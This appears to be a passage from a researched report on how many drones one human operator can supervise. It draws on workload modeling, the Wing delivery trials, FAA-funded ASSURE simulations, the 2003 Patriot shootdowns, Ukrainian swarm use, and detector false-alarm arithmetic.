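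Four aircraft looked like too many even without the search. McGrogan and Schneider (2011), in *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, a thesis at the Air Force's graduate school, modeled the workload of a Predator pilot. Conflicts between overlapping tasks built up quickly once the pilot had three or more aircraft. With four, even when nothing unusual happened, the pilot was above the model's saturation threshold 21 percent of the time, or about 13 minutes in every hour, and couldn't choose when.

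When McGrogan and Schneider added unexpected events, the modeled workload became unmanageable. They attributed this to overlapping tasks and communication, and concluded that the Air Force needed technology to reduce both. The result comes from a model, so it does not show that real pilots failed with four aircraft. But communication, which better autopilots would not remove, also distracted the Tomahawk operators, many of whom answered chat messages before making urgent decisions.

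Staffing rose instead of falling as planned. GAO's *Actions Needed to Strengthen Management of Unmanned Aerial System Pilots* (2014), an audit by the office that examines government spending for Congress, found that the Air Force had more than tripled its number of active-duty drone pilots since 2008, but that rising demand had still increased their workload significantly since 2007.

The auditors also examined how the Air Force set staffing levels for its drone units. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO*, a news summary of the audit, those levels "did not account for all tasks these units complete." According to the service's own guidance, having too few crews harms both combat capability and flight safety. If planners had already underestimated the work of crews with one aircraft, a calculation based on that estimate would also understate the work of a pilot with four. Suppose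 flying one aircraft takes 20 percent of a pilot's time and other duties take another 20 percent. A planner who overlooks the other duties would expect a pilot with four aircraft to be busy 80 percent of the time, but the true figure would be 100 percent.

These documents suggest that demand for patrols kept crews busy while the tools for sharing aircraft lagged behind. They do not show that a failed test ended the plan. A shortage of pilots makes such tools more useful, but it also leaves fewer pilots available to test them.

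The half-hour test with three Reapers in December 2023 was therefore a modest step after 14 years. It covered the flying and navigation loops but did not test whether an operator could search three camera feeds at once.

### Wing's pilots and their delivery drones

The strongest evidence that managing more drones doesn't always worsen performance comes from commercial delivery. In the Wing evaluation by Adams and colleagues, six pilots had similar workloads with about 30 drones and with an average of 76. They were real operators using nearly their usual displays for an hour at a time. In those respects, the test was closer to real work than almost any of the target-search experiments.

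The pilots' task explains much of the result. Each sat at two monitors showing a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas and Fort Worth. The drones took orders and delivered packages by themselves. The pilots watched for low-flying crewed aircraft and bad weather, and their main decision was whether to pause launches.

Eye tracking showed that nearly half of participants' glances went to the display of crewed aircraft, 21 percent to the map of their own drones, and 3 percent to the weather report. With the larger fleet, the share that went to their own drones dropped slightly, from 23 to 19 percent.

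The researchers multiplied the number of drones by about 2.6 but left the number of events almost unchanged. Each hour, the pilots had to deal with three crewed aircraft and one change in the weather. This fits the view that events drive the workload, but it gives no reason to think that a pilot could manage 76 drones that each sent pictures to check.

Pilots' awareness looks good on average but worse at the moment when it mattered most. They got 18 questions in each session and answered 93 percent correctly with the smaller fleets and 96 percent with the larger one. But most of the questions came when nothing had changed and asked whether the pilot expected to change anything soon, so the right answer was "no."

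In the last ten minutes of each session, the weather report changed to conditions that required a pause. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if the pilot had not paused the system and did not expect to. With the smaller fleets, four of the six pilots were wrong about two minutes after the change, and three were still wrong nearly six minutes after it. Pilots did much better in the second session, with the larger fleet, probably because they had learned to expect the change. The overall score was high because events were rare, so a pilot who did nothing was usually right, as a detector that never raises an alert would be.

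In slides on future systems for avoiding other aircraft, the NASA researchers Sadler and Brandt cite earlier work in which controlling several drones raised workload considerably and reduced situation awareness and efficiency. They say the workable number depends largely on the automation and the task load. That is compatible with the Wing result, since Wing's drones require little pilot input.

### Models in place of a trial

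The FAA needed a more general answer because its rules barred one person from operating several small drones at once. Julie Adams was also first author of the report on ASSURE's project, which studied two kinds of work. In one, a supervisor oversaw up to 100 delivery drones with independent jobs. In the other, a supervisor directed up to 11 drones that worked together to light controlled fires along a ridge, some dropping burning spheres and others watching the fire. Neither the project nor the Wing evaluation involved military target identification.

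The researchers had planned a trial with human participants but dropped it in September 2021. They expanded the modeling instead, partly because no suitable system was available for a trial. They used IMPRINT, a US Army program that simulates a person working through a list of tasks. Its standard version adds the same amount of workload for every extra drone, which the team considered unrealistic. A person scanning a map does not take twice as long to scan 80 symbols as 40. They therefore used a logarithmic formula:

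workload = *a* × (1 + *r* × ln *n*)

In the formula, *a* is the workload from one drone, *n* is the number of drones, ln is the natural logarithm and *r* sets how fast the workload grows as drones are added. For the Wing evaluation, Adams and colleagues chose *r* = 0.5, partly based on experience with military swarm field exercises. The formula then gives 2.7 times the workload of a single drone for 30 drones and 3.2 times for 76, an increase of about 17 percent.

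Even this gentle curve greatly overestimated workload. With the extra load from events and questions included, the model's scores averaged 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one, on a scale where 60 counts as overload. The pilots' measured workload generally stayed between 20 and 59, the normal range. In the simulated fire mission, the supervisor was often overloaded with only four drones, and the ASSURE team suspected that this workload estimate was too high.

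Some of ASSURE's findings follow from how the team built the model. It reported that the number of drones was a main driver of workload, but the formula makes workload rise with every drone. It also found that the length of shifts and breaks made no significant difference to the delivery supervisor. The basic model did not let performance decline over time, so a long shift could hardly have mattered. The program also lowered workload by 10 percent when the simulated supervisor's mind wandered, so a distracted supervisor appeared to have a lower workload than an attentive one.

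The simulations are more useful for comparing procedures. They covered a lost link, a midair collision and an emergency in the airspace. Workload rose slightly when the supervisor handed the affected drone to a colleague who handled only such problems, and rose more when the supervisor dealt with a lost link or a collision without help. An emergency that grounded many drones reduced the workload, because fewer remained to watch. The simulations never included two problems at once, which is when a supervisor would need the colleague's help most.

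It is uncertain how often such problems occur. Industry experts told the team that each drone might have an unexpected event about once a week and would usually handle it without help. At that rate, 100 drones would produce about 14 events a day, or one every 42 minutes in a ten-hour operating day. If the drones resolved nine in ten themselves, the supervisor would face one or two a day. That is a light load, but the supervisor would go for long stretches with nothing to keep them alert.

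ASSURE concluded that none of the earlier research supported any claim about a safe number of drones per person. The Wing evaluation has since made a large number look plausible for delivery, but neither project gives a figure for target identification.

### Fifteen seconds to stop a missile

Military engagements can leave an operator much less time than a delivery pilot has. The best-known real case of management by exception is the Patriot shootings of 2003, in which crews with unreliable displays had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. A British inquiry found that the Patriot software had classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars.

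To use a veto, an operator has to notice the proposal, suspect that it is wrong, find evidence and act. Laboratory times suggest that the 15 seconds Patriot crews had is a tight limit. Cadets at the Air Force Academy took 6 to 8 seconds to accept or reject a new route using two simple rules. Illinois pilots whose alarm often went off falsely took 23 seconds to report a real failure when they were busy. The MIT operators who supervised armed drones by exception had 30 seconds and still probably let the software attack two or three forbidden targets.

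Short countdowns are harder to meet when an operator supervises more vehicles. If a check takes 6 seconds and three 15-second countdowns start together, the operator can finish two checks but not the third. Under management by consent, the third attack would wait, but under management by exception it would go ahead without a completed check. A capacity figure from an experiment without such countdowns would not account for this, because a late decision there only causes delay.

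Rare targets were also part of the problem in 2003. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the Patriot system had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a threat, it would have made about four mistakes. The board found that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Operators who almost never see a false classification under those conditions get little practice at recognizing one.

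The Patriot crews were operating a missile battery, so their case is not evidence of how many drones they could have managed. But it shows that a person's formal power to object can be of little use when time is short and the display gives them the same wrong information the software is using.

### Strike drones in Ukraine

In September 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer to coordinate drone attacks in more than 100 missions. A typical mission had three drones, one for reconnaissance and two carrying small bombs, and the unit had used up to eight. People chose the target, and the drones worked out among themselves when each would strike.

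With the software, the unit needed three people for such a mission (a planner, a drone operator and a navigator) instead of nine. That is one drone per person with three drones, and fewer than three per person with eight. Counting only the drone operator would give a limit of three to eight drones, but would leave out the two colleagues who did part of the work. Laboratory limits usually assume that one person does everything, so they are not comparable with the unit's figures.

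The task also differs from those in most of the experiments, because people picked the target before the attack. The operator's job therefore resembled that of the Tomahawk personnel, who sent missiles to targets that someone else had identified. Crew sizes and mission counts do not show how often operators chose the wrong target, how long they took, or how many drones they could have managed before making mistakes. Combat results would also need careful reading, because units tend to use a new system where they expect it to work, and nobody may ever learn what a destroyed vehicle was.

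Most cheap drones still needed one operator each, as Drake noted in 2026. Operators in the field therefore controlled far fewer drones than those in the laboratory experiments. The reasons included jamming, cost and unreliable software as well as the limits of human attention.

### What onboard detectors change

The biggest difference between current systems and the older experiments is software that finds objects in the video as the drone flies. Operators had to look at each video to see the Air Force's magenta corners. A modern detector can send cropped pictures to one list, so the operator doesn't need to watch the videos and can check each object more quickly. But the software examines every object that passes every camera, so it can also produce far more pictures than a person would have stopped to inspect.

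The prevalence example illustrates the effect on capacity. If each drone's camera passes 2,000 objects an hour, 0.1 percent of them targets, and the detector has the same 95 percent hit rate and 1 percent false-alarm rate as the operator above, each drone sends about 22 pictures an hour. At 15 seconds each, these take 9 percent of the operator's time, so under a 70 percent ceiling the operator can manage seven drones. With a better camera that passes 10,000 objects an hour, each drone sends about 109 pictures, which take 46 percent of the operator's time, and the operator can manage only one.

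| Camera and detector | Seconds per check | Pictures per drone per hour | Drones at 70 percent utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 objects an hour, 1% false alarms | 15 | 22 | 7 |
| 10,000 objects an hour, 1% false alarms | 15 | 109 | 1 |
| 10,000 objects an hour, 1% false alarms | 5 | 109 | 4 |
| 10,000 objects an hour, 0.1% false alarms | 15 | 19 | 8 |

Cutting the checking time to a third raises the limit from one drone to four, and cutting false alarms to a tenth raises it to eight. A buyer who wants fewer operators should therefore care more about the detector's false-alarm rate, measured on realistic terrain, than about a faster display. The drone count also exaggerates the drop in total coverage, because the one drone with the better camera searches five times as much as each of the seven others.

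Raising the detector's threshold is the easy way to reduce false alarms, but if the hit rate then falls from 95 to 70 percent, the operator never sees 30 of every 100 targets and gets no sign of them. In the older video experiments, an alert operator could still catch targets the software missed, but an operator who works only from a list of detections cannot, even with time to spare.

Dunlap's operators came to approve proposals automatically because the software was usually right. At 0.1 percent prevalence, a detector like the one in the example is usually wrong, so operators may get used to rejecting its pictures. After rejecting ten in a row, an operator may reject the eleventh just as quickly, even though it shows a real target. Testing for this would take long sessions with very few targets, which are expensive because each hour yields little data. With two targets per drone per hour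 and seven drones, an operator would see about 13 real targets in an hour, too few to tell a hit rate of 95 percent from one of 85.
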